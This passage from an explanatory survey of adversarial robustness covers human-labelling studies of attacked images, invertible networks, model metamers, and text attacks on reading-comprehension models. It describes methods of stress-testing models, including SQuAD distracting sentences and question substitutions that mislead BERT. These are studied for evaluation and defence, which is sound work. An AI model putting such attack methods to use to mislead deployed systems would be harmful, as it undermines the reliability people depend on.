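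For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite two earlier results. Sharif and colleagues reported in 2018 that changes of 25/255 could reliably fool human labellers. Tsipras and colleagues reported in 2019 that changes of 32/255, designed using a network robust only to very small perturbations, can gradually turn a picture into one of another class. Other researchers were training classifiers to keep the same answer under changes of up to 32/255, and Tramèr and colleagues suggest these classifiers may already be too invariant.

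*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* sorts the CIFAR-10 radii into three ranges. It treats changes of up to 8/255 as imperceptible. At 16/255, some altered pictures look partly like another class and others look unchanged. At 32/255, the labels of many pictures change, and the paper regards robustness there as practically irrelevant. For the house numbers in SVHN, it treats changes of up to 4/255 as imperceptible.

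The paper also suggests that contrast determines how much a picture can change before its label does. If an object is 16 brightness levels lighter than its background, an attacker can make it vanish by darkening the object by 8 levels and lightening the background by 8. If the object is 200 levels lighter, the same attack leaves a difference of 184. In the paper's examples, low-contrast pictures change their label at smaller radii than high-contrast ones. But the evidence for this, and for the three ranges, is a set of sample pictures, with no count of how people labelled them.

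### Training at 16/255 with a perceptual distance

For the middle range, the paper proposes the method outlined earlier, which alternates between two kinds of altered picture. It calls this oracle-aligned adversarial training. With a maximum radius of 16/255, the training runs as follows:

1. For the first quarter of training, attack each picture at 4/255 and train the network to give the attacked picture the same prediction as the original.
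2. Raise the radius steadily, so that it reaches 12/255 three quarters of the way through training and 16/255 at the end.
3. From 12/255 onwards, treat alternate pictures differently. For half of them, search for a change that raises the network's loss, but subtract a penalty proportional to the LPIPS distance from the original. Train the network to keep its original prediction on the result.
4. For the other half, run the attack without the penalty at a radius of at least 16/255. Then trim this change back to the current radius, and train the network on the trimmed version towards a blend of two predictions.

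The LPIPS penalty in step 3 takes the place of a human check, and an averaged copy of the network in training computes it. The blend in step 4 is

$$\alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha) f(x + \hat\delta),$$

where δ̂ is the full, untrimmed change and f gives a probability for each class. Suppose α is 0.8 and a picture of a frog starts to look like a deer. If the network gives "frog" a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.3 after the full change, the target for the trimmed picture is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. Standard adversarial training would demand full confidence in "frog".

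In 2022 this method improved on AWP, then the leading method on RobustBench (a public leaderboard of robust classifiers) among those that used no extra training data. AWP perturbs the network's weights during training as well as the pictures. The figures are for the same architecture on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Unaltered pictures | AutoAttack at 8/255 | Gradient-free attacks at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
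| AWP | 85.36% | 56.17% | 30.87% |
| Oracle-aligned | 85.32% | 58.04% | 35.31% |

The last column uses attacks that only query the network's output. The researchers chose them because they wanted pictures that keep their human label, and attacks that follow a robust network's gradients tend to add features of another class. This choice is another stand-in for the oracle. It is reasonable, but nobody asked people whether the attacked pictures had kept their labels.

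Removing both the penalty and the blend from a smaller network lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures from 80.24% to 77.16%, but raised its accuracy under a gradient-based attack at 16/255 from 22.73% to 24.93%. The full method's lower accuracy under attack would be preferable if the attack had changed the class that some pictures show. Otherwise, the method gave up some robustness. Its gains over AWP were larger on high-contrast pictures, which are less likely to change their label, and this favours the first explanation.

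### Robust networks as guides to human judgement

When an attacker follows a robust network's gradients, pictures of another class appear, so such a network can help find small changes that affect human judgement. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* tested this with 119 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The researchers started from photographs in nine classes (dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect) and used four versions of one network to guide the changes. One version was trained normally, and the other three were trained adversarially at ℓ2 radii of 1, 3 and 10.

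Each session had 100 main trials. In each trial, the participant saw a picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of the nine classes, with no time limit. The researchers kept only pictures that at least two people had judged. They also showed plain circles and triangles to estimate how often each person answered carelessly, and corrected for it.

The earlier result, in which about 90% of answers changed at ℓ2 size 30, used the network trained at radius 3, the most effective guide for the attack. That result alone could mean that the pictures had become hard to read, since participants could not answer "cannot tell". A separate experiment gave the attack a target, such as making a dog look like a crab. People then chose the target 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for random guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target class, up to the same ℓ2 size, had no measurable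 effect.

The effect didn't depend much on the starting picture:

| Starting picture | Answers naming the target |
|---|---|
| Photograph from the usual dataset | 60% |
| Photograph of the same classes from elsewhere | 51% |
| Arbitrary photograph from the internet or social media | 55% |
| Random noise | 70% |

Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often people chose a class other than the original. The 2018 experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, by contrast, relied on very short exposures.

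The main limitation is that the experiment shows people's labels changing at an ℓ2 size of 30, roughly five times the largest the ImageNet benchmark allows. A change within the benchmark's ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 can have an ℓ2 size of at most 388 × 4/255 = 6.1. A change of 30 is also ten times the radius at which the best guide was trained, and it moves each colour value by about 20 brightness levels on average. It is still small compared with the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, which is about 130 according to the paper. The researchers also made ℓ∞ versions and found by inspection that the effects looked comparable, which is weaker evidence than the participants' answers.

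A perturbation typically had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as often as those of a separately trained copy of the guide network. Over some range of sizes, then, the network has switched its answer and most people haven't, which is a sensitivity failure. At larger sizes, both have often switched. An invariance failure would require people to switch at a smaller size than the network.

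### People reading a benchmark's attack images

The evidence at 8/255 comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, which began with a different question. Its researchers wanted to know why robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still so far from 100%. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures, and fitted the loss under attack to a formula. For generated pictures of perfect quality it reads

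$$L = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} + E,$$

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, but E remains. The researchers converted this leftover loss into an accuracy of about 90%. Even reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024.

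A fitted constant doesn't identify the cause of the remaining errors. It could reflect the architecture or the training method, since all the networks were of one type, so the researchers looked at the attacked images. Their best network had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, meaning it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can read images, classified all 2,629 attacked versions and marked each answer as high or low confidence. The three people then classified the unaltered versions.

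The study calls an attacked picture valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. It found 727 pictures invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the labellers gave the same wrong class, such as a different animal. The study calls these pictures deceptive and the rest, which show no clear object, ambiguous.

| Test pictures under attack at 8/255 | Number |
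|---|---|
| Network gives the original class | 7,371 |
| Network is wrong, original class still visible | 1,902 |
| Network and most people give the same other class | About 284 |
| Network is wrong, no clear object | About 443 |

On CIFAR-10, a change of 8 brightness levels (8/255) changed the label people gave some pictures, even though the closest training pictures with different labels are about 54 levels apart. These results contradict the assumption that perturbations within 8/255 always preserve the human label.

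The panel was very small, though, and its members knew the purpose of the study. Some of the pictures were also hard even before the attack. The network's accuracy on unaltered pictures was 93.68%, so it had already misclassified about 632 of the 2,629. The rule for validity is fairly generous, because one confident person is enough, which should limit how many pictures are wrongly called invalid. A panel of outsiders might still arrive at a noticeably different number.

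### The highest score a benchmark can award

As with the relabelled digits, a classifier that always agreed with people would lose accuracy on pictures like these. The 284 deceptive pictures alone would limit its robust accuracy to about 97%. People have no settled answer for the ambiguous pictures, so the classifier could give the original class without contradicting anyone. If it got all of those wrong as well, its robust accuracy would be about 93%.

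The study's own estimate of human performance is lower, at 90.46%. It assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 pictures that the network got right, and adds their average score on the other 2,629, which works out at about 64%. The study attributes the 10-point shortfall from a perfect score to invalid images, but ordinary human error explains part of it. People's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the unaltered versions. They therefore got 85% of the unaltered versions right if that drop is relative, or 89% if it is in percentage points. Ordinary mistakes would then account for 3 to 4 of the 10 points.

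The close match between 90.46% and the 90% from the scaling formula is therefore less impressive than it looks. According to the study, its human score also doesn't estimate how people would do under an attack aimed at them. The pictures were the ones that fooled a particular network, and a search aimed at people could find more changes that fool them, so all of these ceilings could be too high.

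The researchers propose leaving invalid pictures out of the test, which raises their network's score to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. The network's new score may be too high, because the ball around a discarded picture can also contain a valid image that the network misclassifies. Limiting the attack to valid images, which the researchers also recommend, would avoid this problem. Counting the network's answer as correct when most people give the same answer would instead raise its score from 73.7% to about 76.6%.

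Robust accuracy has risen a little since that study. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compares the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. The top models on its four leaderboards all use MeanSparse, a method that modifies a robust network after training:

| Benchmark | Unaltered pictures | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
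| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead places the 73.71% network first on CIFAR-10, perhaps because it used an older copy of the leaderboard. The difference is under two points. Bunzel also notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the best scores on that leaderboard may not be the best overall.

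With a ceiling of 93% to 97%, the best CIFAR-10 model has about 18 to 22 points left to gain, instead of the 25 it would have if the ceiling were 100%. Most of the remaining errors are therefore sensitivity failures. In the human study, people could see the original class in 1,902 of the 2,629 pictures that the network got wrong.

### Has a model kept the old label?

None of the 2,629 attacked pictures can be an invariance failure, because the model's answer on each differs from the original class. On the 284 deceptive pictures, the human label also changed and the model's answer matched it, but robust error counted that answer as wrong.

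On MNIST, one defended model's robust accuracy exceeded the ceiling for a classifier that always agrees with people, which is evidence of invariance failures. The same comparison gives no such evidence on CIFAR-10, where a robust accuracy of 75% is far below any estimate of the ceiling. Tramèr and colleagues anticipated this in 2020, writing that the conflict wasn't yet apparent on complex tasks because nobody could train strongly robust models for them.

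People have given new labels to attack photographs at the standard CIFAR-10 radius, but none of these studies shows a model whose prediction stayed the same on a photograph that people relabelled. This hasn't been shown at larger radii either. Researchers have trained networks at 16/255 and 32/255, where label changes are easier to find, but haven't asked people to label the pictures on which those networks' predictions stayed the same.

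There is some reason to expect such failures at 8/255. Preliminary results in the scaling study indicate that the attacks used in training can also produce invalid pictures. Adversarial training gives those pictures their original label, so it teaches the network an invariance failure wherever people see a definite new class. A network may not learn that failure, and this one evidently had not on the 284 deceptive pictures.

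Testing other robust classifiers on the 284 deceptive pictures could reveal such a failure without collecting new labels. A model would have an invariance failure within the standard radius if it labelled the original photograph correctly and gave the altered one the same label. ImageNet would need a human study first, because the evidence of label changes there comes from perturbations of ℓ∞ size 16/255 and ℓ2 size 19 or more, well beyond the 4/255 that the benchmark allows.

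## Images a network treats alike and people do not

The attacks on digits and photographs searched for label changes close to a given picture. A network also gives matching outputs to pictures that are far apart. These pictures are hard to examine because ordinary networks discard information, and nobody can work back from a set of scores to all the pictures that produce it.

### A network that runs in reverse

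Jacobsen and colleagues avoided this problem in 2018 with a network that discards nothing until its last step, which they call a fully invertible RevNet. In its simplest form, each block splits the incoming numbers into two halves, a and b. It passes a on unchanged and replaces b with b + g(a), where g is a small neural network. Anyone who has the output can compute g(a) from a and subtract it to recover b. Other steps between the blocks mix the numbers, so every output can depend on every pixel.

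For an MNIST digit, 784 numbers go in and 784 come out. Ten of them are the logits, z_s. The classifier ignores the other 774, which the researchers call nuisance variables, z_n. To make a picture with exactly the same logits as x₁, they take the nuisance variables from a second picture x₂ and run the network F backwards:

$$x^* = F^{-1}\big(z_s(x_1),\, z_n(x_2)\big).$$

Suppose a picture were only two numbers, (a, b), with z_s = a and z_n = b + a². The picture (1, 2) gives z_s = 1 and z_n = 3, and the picture (3, 1) gives z_s = 3 and z_n = 10. A picture with the first z_s and the second z_n must have a = 1 and b = 10 − 1 = 9. This new picture, (1, 9), has the same z_s as (1, 2).

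In the published examples, combining the logits of one handwritten digit with the nuisance variables of another gives a picture that looks like the second digit. If the nuisance variables held only handwriting style, combining the logits of a 3 with the nuisance variables of an 8 would give a 3 in the style of the 8. With ImageNet photographs, the combined pictures also showed the content of the second photograph, sometimes with coloured artefacts, while all 1,000 logits were exactly those of the first.

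Jacobsen and colleagues judged the combined pictures by eye instead of asking a panel to label them, but one measurement supports their judgement. They trained a separate classifier on the 774 nuisance variables of ordinary digits, and it misclassified 0.34% of test digits, compared with 0.39% for the logits. The variables that the network ignores therefore identify the digit about as accurately as the ones it uses. When a picture combines the logits of a 3 with the nuisance variables of an 8, the original network must give the same answer it gave for the 3, and the separate classifier must give the same answer it gave for the 8.

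The network's top answer was wrong on 29.5% of ImageNet test photographs, which is between the error rates of ResNet-18 (30.4%) and the larger ResNet-50 (24.7%). But an invertible network has to keep all the information about its input, so its results might not apply to ordinary networks. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore attacked a standard ResNet-152 by adjusting one photograph over 3,000 steps to match its logits to those of another. They again obtained pictures with different content and nearly the same logits.

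If the adjusted photograph hardly changes, it is also a sensitivity example relative to the original photograph. The ResNet-152 result therefore isn't evidence of a new set of errors, although matching all 1,000 logits is a much closer match than matching only the label.

A further test used the two-spheres task with no coordinates hidden from the model. The researchers trained an invertible network on points from 100-dimensional spheres of radius 1 and 10. The network classified all 100,000 held-out points correctly, but the researchers could still move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's prediction.

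### Why ordinary training allows this

Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. This penalty is zero when the network is certain and right. It depends only on the logits, so once they predict the label well, using other evidence in the picture can lower the penalty only slightly.

Jacobsen and colleagues express this in terms of mutual information, written I(y; z), which measures how much knowing z reduces uncertainty about the label y. With ten equally common digits, the uncertainty before seeing a picture is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. Since the invertible network loses nothing, the information in the picture divides exactly between its two groups of outputs, in either order:

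$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n \mid z_s) = I(y;z_n) + I(y;z_s \mid z_n).$$

The vertical bar means "once the other group is known". Cross-entropy training raises I(y; z_s) towards 3.32 bits but doesn't restrict I(y; z_n), which could be zero, or could also be 3.32 bits if the nuisance variables contain a second copy of the evidence.

Their remedy, the independence cross-entropy loss, penalises that second copy. A nuisance classifier tries to predict the label from z_n, while the network tries to make the logits informative and the nuisance classifier fail. For one labelled picture, with p as the probability from the logits and q as the probability from the nuisance classifier, the contest is

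$$\min_{\text{network}} \; \max_{\text{nuisance classifier}} \; \big[-\log p(y \mid z_s) + \log q(y \mid z_n)\big].$$

They also add a term that encourages statistical independence between z_s and z_n. The new training did not reduce accuracy on ordinary MNIST digits, where the test error was 0.38%. In the published examples, changing the nuisance variables now altered only the digit's style.

A theorem in the paper says that the logits will then keep all the available label information even if someone alters the data. It rests on three assumptions:

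- Training removes all label information from the nuisance variables, so I(y; z_n) = 0.
- The alteration doesn't put any back.
- After the alteration, the logits are at least as informative alone as they are when the nuisance variables are known.

The third assumption excludes cases where neither group alone gives any information about the label but the two together determine it. For example, if the label is 1 exactly when two bits differ, neither bit alone helps predict it, and removing label information from the second would not make the first more informative.

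The MNIST experiment didn't meet the first assumption. A new classifier trained on the nuisance variables misclassified 27.7% of test digits, whereas guessing would misclassify about 90%. By Fano's inequality, this error rate means that the nuisance variables carried at least 1.6 of the 3.3 bits of label information. Jacobsen and colleagues had therefore removed at most slightly more than half of that information, though they say they had removed most of it.

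The theorem also guarantees less than it appears to. As printed, it states that the logits keep as much information as the training pictures contained. The proof shows only that they keep as much as the altered pictures contain, which could be very little if the alteration blurs every digit. Logits can also be informative without being accurate, since logits that always favoured 4 for a 3 and 3 for a 4 would be exactly as informative as correct ones.

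### Digits with a planted clue

To test the new loss, the researchers made two versions of MNIST in which the training pictures contain an easy clue to the digit. In the first, called binary shiftMNIST, one pixel at the left edge reveals the digit by its position. The test pictures lack this pixel. In the second, each digit has its own type of background texture during training, but the test pictures pair digits and textures at random.

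| Network and training | Error with the clue | Binary code removed | Textures shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 0.00% in both | 73.80% | 87.83% |
| Invertible, cross-entropy | 0.00% and 0.18% | 57.09% | 73.71% |
| Invertible, independence loss | 0.02% and 0.53% | 34.73% | 59.99% |

Where the binary and texture versions differ, the middle column gives the binary version first and the texture version second. With shuffled textures, the ResNet did barely better than random guessing, which would be wrong 90% of the time.

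Changing only the loss reduced the invertible network's error by 22.36 percentage points in the binary version and 13.72 points in the texture version. Jacobsen and colleagues report gains of 38.33 and 27.84 points, but they compare the invertible network trained with the new loss to a ResNet, so their gains include the effect of a different architecture. Their figures also give a first gain of 39.07 points (73.80 − 34.73), not 38.33.

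The smaller gains are still large, and they support the account of cross-entropy, because the network made little use of the digit's shape when something easier predicted the label. But even with the independence loss, the network misclassified a third of the digits after a single pixel was removed, and people would easily recognise all of them. The researchers also chose clues that satisfy the theorem's conditions, whereas real photographs contain many partly reliable clues, and nobody knows in advance which ones will disappear.

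A wrong answer on a shuffled texture can be a sensitivity failure or an invariance failure, depending on the reference picture, so these error rates don't measure invariance failures separately.

### What adversarial training does to internal matches

Training on perturbed pictures also changes which pictures match inside a network. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared ordinary ResNet-50 networks with ones adversarially trained in ℓ2. They looked at the representation R(x), the activations in the layer just before the logits. Starting from a photograph x₁, they searched for the change δ that minimises

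$$\|R(x_1 + \delta) - R(x_2)\|_2,$$

where x₂ is an unrelated photograph.

In the ordinary network, the search brought the representation close to that of x₂ while the picture still looked like x₁. In the robust network, the picture came to look like x₂. This happened with several starting pictures, including random noise, and when x₂ belonged to a class absent from the training data.

A network that resists small changes is hard to steer with them, so the researchers also limited the size of δ. The robust network's representation came close to the target only when the limit was far larger than the training radius. Even at small limits, recognisable features of x₂ began to appear. Adversarial training therefore affected the network well beyond the norm balls it trained on.

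Engstrom and colleagues attribute this to the choice of perturbations. A network that learns to ignore changes people ignore will share more of people's invariances, and will probably rely on features more like theirs. The explanation is plausible, but Engstrom and colleagues support the resemblance with example pictures and did not measure what people saw in them.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) later had people judge such pictures. They define a model metamer as an input that produces nearly the same activations as a natural input at a chosen stage of a network. To make one, they start from white noise and adjust it until the activations match. They keep the result only if the match is far closer than that between random pairs of natural inputs and the network gives it the same label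 as the natural input.

People then chose which of 16 kinds of object each picture showed. For ten ordinary image networks, metamers from early stages tended to resemble the original picture, but recognition fell towards chance for those from the latest stages, many of which looked like noise. The pattern was the same for two speech networks, where people chose a word from 793 options. Metamers from networks trained without labels were also hard to recognise, so cross-entropy training can't be the whole explanation.

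Feather and colleagues found that some changes to training or architecture made metamers easier for people to recognise. These changes included adversarial training, according to the summary of their work in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025). But people still recognised late-stage metamers from every network much less often than natural inputs. Some changes that improved recognition did not improve robustness, so a standard robustness score can't replace the metamer test.

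When people couldn't recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually couldn't either. If the networks had all learned the same invariances from the task, they should have recognised each other's metamers, so Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has further invariances of its own. Passing their test would not prove that a network shares all of people's invariances, since it might still respond to differences that people ignore.

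Tausani and colleagues searched for more extreme matches by pushing a picture as far as possible from a reference image while keeping the network's output for one class close to its original value. They maximized the distance in pixels, in a middle layer or in a deep layer. An image generator proposed the pictures and an evolutionary algorithm selected among them. They then asked 25 people to sort the results into 12 categories.

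People recognised the pictures from an ℓ2-robust ResNet-50 more often than those from an ordinary one, which supports the earlier findings. The advantage was largest when the method pushed pixels apart. It shrank for deeper layers, because the robust network's pictures became harder to recognise while the ordinary network's became easier. ℓ∞-trained networks didn't show this decline, but that test used other robust networks instead of people to classify the pictures.

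The match in this study is loose, as the chosen class's output fell by 34% on average in a preliminary test that pushed pixels apart in the robust network. The method also doesn't constrain the other classes' outputs, so a picture could keep most of its "cup" score and still receive another label. The generator learned from natural pictures, so it probably made the results look more natural than an unrestricted search would have.

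### More human-like inside, yet slower to change its label

These studies seem to conflict with the digit experiments, where adversarially trained networks more often kept the old label after people had switched to a new one. This is partly because matching activations is a much stricter condition than matching labels. Suppose a network gives a picture of a 3 a logit of 9 for "3" and 2 for "5". Someone adds a faint stroke, people now read a 5, and the logits change to 6 and 5. The two pictures are not metamers, because their logits differ. But "3" still has the highest logit, so the altered picture is an invariance adversarial example at the level of the label.

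A robust network can have fewer pairs of images that look different to people but produce similar activations, and yet more altered images near its decision boundary that keep their original label. Adversarial training directly encourages the network to keep the label, because it penalises any loss of confidence in that label within the ball of allowed perturbations around each training image. Keeping the label is an error if people would label the altered image differently.

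The argument by Engstrom and colleagues also depends on the choice of ball, since it assumes that people ignore the perturbations used in training. This is reasonable for the small ℓ2 changes they used on photographs, but false for MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, where a person could edit the pixels of most digits so that people would label them differently. The same training method could therefore bring a network's judgements closer to people's on photographs but move them further away on digits.

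This doesn't explain everything, because in the experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, even training radii below 0.1 made networks miss more of the new digits, although changes that small rarely alter what people read. None of these studies ran both tests. It would help to run them on the same networks, by making metamers for the robust digit classifiers and asking people to label photographs with small changes that a robust ImageNet network ignores.

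### Pictures that keep their label and lose their content

Most late-stage metamers show no object, and the 2020 definition of an invariance example excludes such pictures. However, a classifier that has to label them can still do so with low confidence.

Borji makes such pictures by reversing the usual distance limit. In place of a small change that alters the prediction, he looks for an x′ with

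$$D(x, x') > \varepsilon_l \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') = y,$$

where D is ℓ2 distance, ε_l is now a minimum and y is the correct original label. Each step of the attack raises the network's confidence in y. If the picture is still too close to the original, the attack pushes it outwards to the required distance.

The formula doesn't require the pictures to be unrecognisable. Another clear photograph of a cat satisfies both conditions, because it lies far from the first one and gets the label "cat". Borji therefore tested separately whether the pictures were unrecognisable. He used a second classifier, VGG-11, as a proxy because its architecture differs from that of the attacked ResNet-18, and he ran a pilot with five people. As a control, he added random noise of the same ℓ2 size to each original. The figures below are for CIFAR-10, where a change of size 16 moves each colour value by an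 average of about 74 out of 255 levels.

| ℓ2 distance | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked network | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second classifier, attacked pictures | 93% | 96.5% | 80% | 64% | 48.5% |
| Second classifier, random noise | 93% | 54% | 20% | 15% | 14.5% |
| People, attacked pictures | 85% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 8% |
| People, random noise | 85% | 81% | 50% | 44% | 5% |

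At the largest distance, people chose "cannot tell" for 83% of the attacked pictures, while the attacked network kept the original label with almost complete confidence. The pilot gathered only 12 answers to attacked pictures at that distance, and one of them (8%) was correct. Even with so few answers, the difference between 8% and 100% is too large to be due to chance.

The second classifier was a poor measure of what people could read. It recognised 48.5% of the most heavily attacked pictures, while people recognised 8%. On noise of size 5, it recognised 20% and people recognised 50%. Random noise harmed the second classifier more than the attack did, which Borji uses to argue that the attack's structure matters and not just the size of the change. The human results don't establish this, because people did better on the attacked pictures at some distances and on the noise at others, and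 the differences were within the uncertainty of such a small sample.

The comparison also changes with the dataset. On ImageNet photographs at the largest distance, CLIP recognised 33% of the attacked pictures and 61% of the noisy ones, so the attack destroyed more content than noise did. On MNIST, the second classifier still recognised 94% of the most heavily attacked digits, which suggests most of them remained readable.

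Attacked pictures can also produce different activations from natural ones. A detector that measures how far a picture's activations lie from those of ordinary training pictures flagged all the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, while detectors based on the network's output flagged none. When Borji added this distance to the attack's objective, the first detector also flagged none, and the attack still preserved the network's label at least 99% of the time at moderate settings. An altered picture can therefore have both ordinary-looking activations and a confident label.

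Borji concludes that adversarial training doesn't help, because a robust network with 45% accuracy under ordinary attacks still kept its label on every picture at the largest distance. But the test counted only unchanged labels, and the pictures might still show the labelled object, since work on robust representations suggests that following a robust network's gradients tends to add recognisable features. Without human labels for these pictures, we can't tell whether the robust network has the same fault.

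### How varied the confidently labelled pictures are

Borji starts from a photograph and preserves its label. Salvatore and colleagues consider all the images that a network confidently assigns to a class, whatever the starting point, and ask how much they vary. They call this set the class's perceptual manifold. They sampled it by adjusting random noise until a standard network was over 90% confident in the class. The samples varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, compared with roughly 10 to 20 for natural photographs.

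The figure of 3,060 is a participation ratio. It uses the amounts of variation λ₁, λ₂, … along the main independent directions of the sampled pictures:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_2^2 + \dots}.$$

If the pictures vary equally in three directions and not at all in any other, the ratio is 3. If the variations are 1, 0.1 and 0.1, the ratio is 1.2²/1.02, or about 1.4, because most of the variation is in one direction.

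This measures how evenly the samples spread, which is not quite the same as the dimension of the set. If a network is 95% sure that a picture shows a cat, it will still be over 90% sure after a tiny change to any pixel. The set therefore extends a little way in every direction, so strictly it has all 3,072 dimensions, whether or not the network is robust.

The ratio also depends on how the pictures are made. They start as noise that varies equally in all 3,072 dimensions, and if a small adjustment is enough to make the network confident, the finished pictures keep nearly all of that variation. A ratio near 3,072 therefore mostly confirms that the network will confidently label almost any patch of noise "cat" after a small adjustment. This makes the high dimension less of a separate explanation for why small adjustments are enough.

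Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the dimension of the sets, measured by participation ratio, fell as robust accuracy rose, reaching about 250 for the most robust network. Salvatore and colleagues also predicted, correctly, that lower-dimensional sets would lie further from random noise. The squared distance from noise to the set rose from near zero for the highest-dimensional sets to about 600 for the lowest. The sampling method partly produces this second result, because samples that stay close to their starting noise also keep its dimension.

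The fixed 90% confidence threshold complicates the first comparison. Ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident on natural photographs, while robust ones are typically 60% to 70% confident on those they classify correctly. The threshold is therefore fairly typical for an ordinary network but extreme for a robust one, which could explain some of the fall in dimension. A threshold matched to each network's usual confidence would be a fairer test.

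The same problem is greater for CLIP. The researchers required a similarity of 0.6 between picture and caption, but photographs that match a simple caption typically score about 0.3, so the set leaves out most real photographs of the object. The set's participation ratio exceeded 135,000 of a possible 150,528, and was just as high for a caption of random letters. CLIP evidently scores a huge variety of noise as a match for any text, but these sets don't represent how it handles ordinary pictures.

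Nearly all the sampled pictures from the 18 networks looked like noise. The exceptions came from the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks. In one network, samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable and had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. This agrees with the findings on robust representations, although Salvatore and colleagues again judged the pictures by eye. None of the 18 networks was trained to reduce the dimension of its classes, so the study can't show whether doing so would make a network more robust, or whether adversarial training simply changes both dimension and robustness.

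## The same two failures in text and in language models

The norms used for images don't apply to sentences, so researchers who study text usually replace the norm ball with a rule about which edits are allowed. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) define two sets of edited versions of each input x. S_x contains the sentences made by replacing words of x with synonyms, and A_x contains those made by replacing one word with its antonym. When the model labels x correctly, they call a sensitivity failure in S_x a fickle adversarial example and an invariance failure in A_x an obstinate one.

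In the experiments, the researchers also use the edit rule in place of the oracle, assuming that synonyms keep the label and antonyms change it. Both kinds of attack can therefore run automatically, whereas invariance attacks on pictures need human labellers.

### One review, two edits

Suppose a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative, and gets the first review below right.

| Review | Words changed | People's label | Model's failure |
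|---|---|---|---|
| I would recommend this film to a friend | 0 | Positive | None |
| I would recommend this movie to a pal | 2 | Positive | Sensitivity, if it answers "negative" |
| I would not recommend this film to a friend | 1 | Negative | Invariance, if it answers "positive" |

A model that mostly counts favourable words could make the invariance error, because the negated sentence still contains "recommend". The number of changed words, like pixel distance, is misaligned with the label, since the negation changes the label with a smaller edit than the two synonyms, which preserve it.

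The edit rule separates these two cases correctly, but it has exceptions. Adding "not" to "The film is bad" gives "The film is not bad", and people may disagree about whether that is a positive review.

### Distracting sentences

An early test of this kind used SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages in which the answer is always a phrase from the passage. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a sentence to the end of each passage that resembled an answer but didn't answer the question. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", they made the sentence in four steps:

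1. Change the key words, so that the question asks which NBC division handles foreign distribution.
2. Pick a fake answer of the right grammatical type, here "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have crowdworkers correct the grammar and reject any sentence that contradicts the true answer.

If several versions passed, the attack used the one that gave the model its worst score. Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score (which gives partial credit for overlapping words) fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. People's score fell from 92.6% to 79.5%, but choosing the worst of several versions also picks out ordinary mistakes. People scored 89.2% when the added sentence was chosen at random. For the four models studied most closely, the wrong answer came from the added sentence in 96.6% of failures.

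Jia and Liang call this weakness "overstability", because the models treat a sentence about NBC as if it were about ABC. But under the definitions used for pictures, it is a sensitivity failure, since the correct answer stays the same. As with pictures, the same confusion can cause an invariance failure when the starting point is different. Suppose the question is which city Tesla moved to in 1880, and the passage says only that Tesla moved to Chicago in 1880. If someone changes the passage to say that Tadakatsu moved to Chicago in 1881, the question no longer has an answer, so a model that still answers "Chicago" has failed to respond to a relevant change.

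Training on such sentences helped less than it first seemed to. One retrained model's F1 under the attack rose from 34.8% to 70.4%, but it scored only 39.2% when the researchers put the sentence at the start of the passage and used different fake answers. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers. *Power in Numbers* (Marcus, 2024) repeated the attack on a newer model, ELECTRA-Small, whose F1 fell from 83.9% to 29.2%. Training with four or five added sentences per passage raised its F1 above 70% on most of the test sets that had several added sentences.

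### Questions that no longer match the answer

In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) tested the invariance failure by changing the question and leaving the passage alone. The language model BERT correctly answered "San Mateo" when asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to after the Spanish attack. When they replaced "Fort Caroline" with "Robert Oppenheimer" in the question, BERT gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 98% to 99%.

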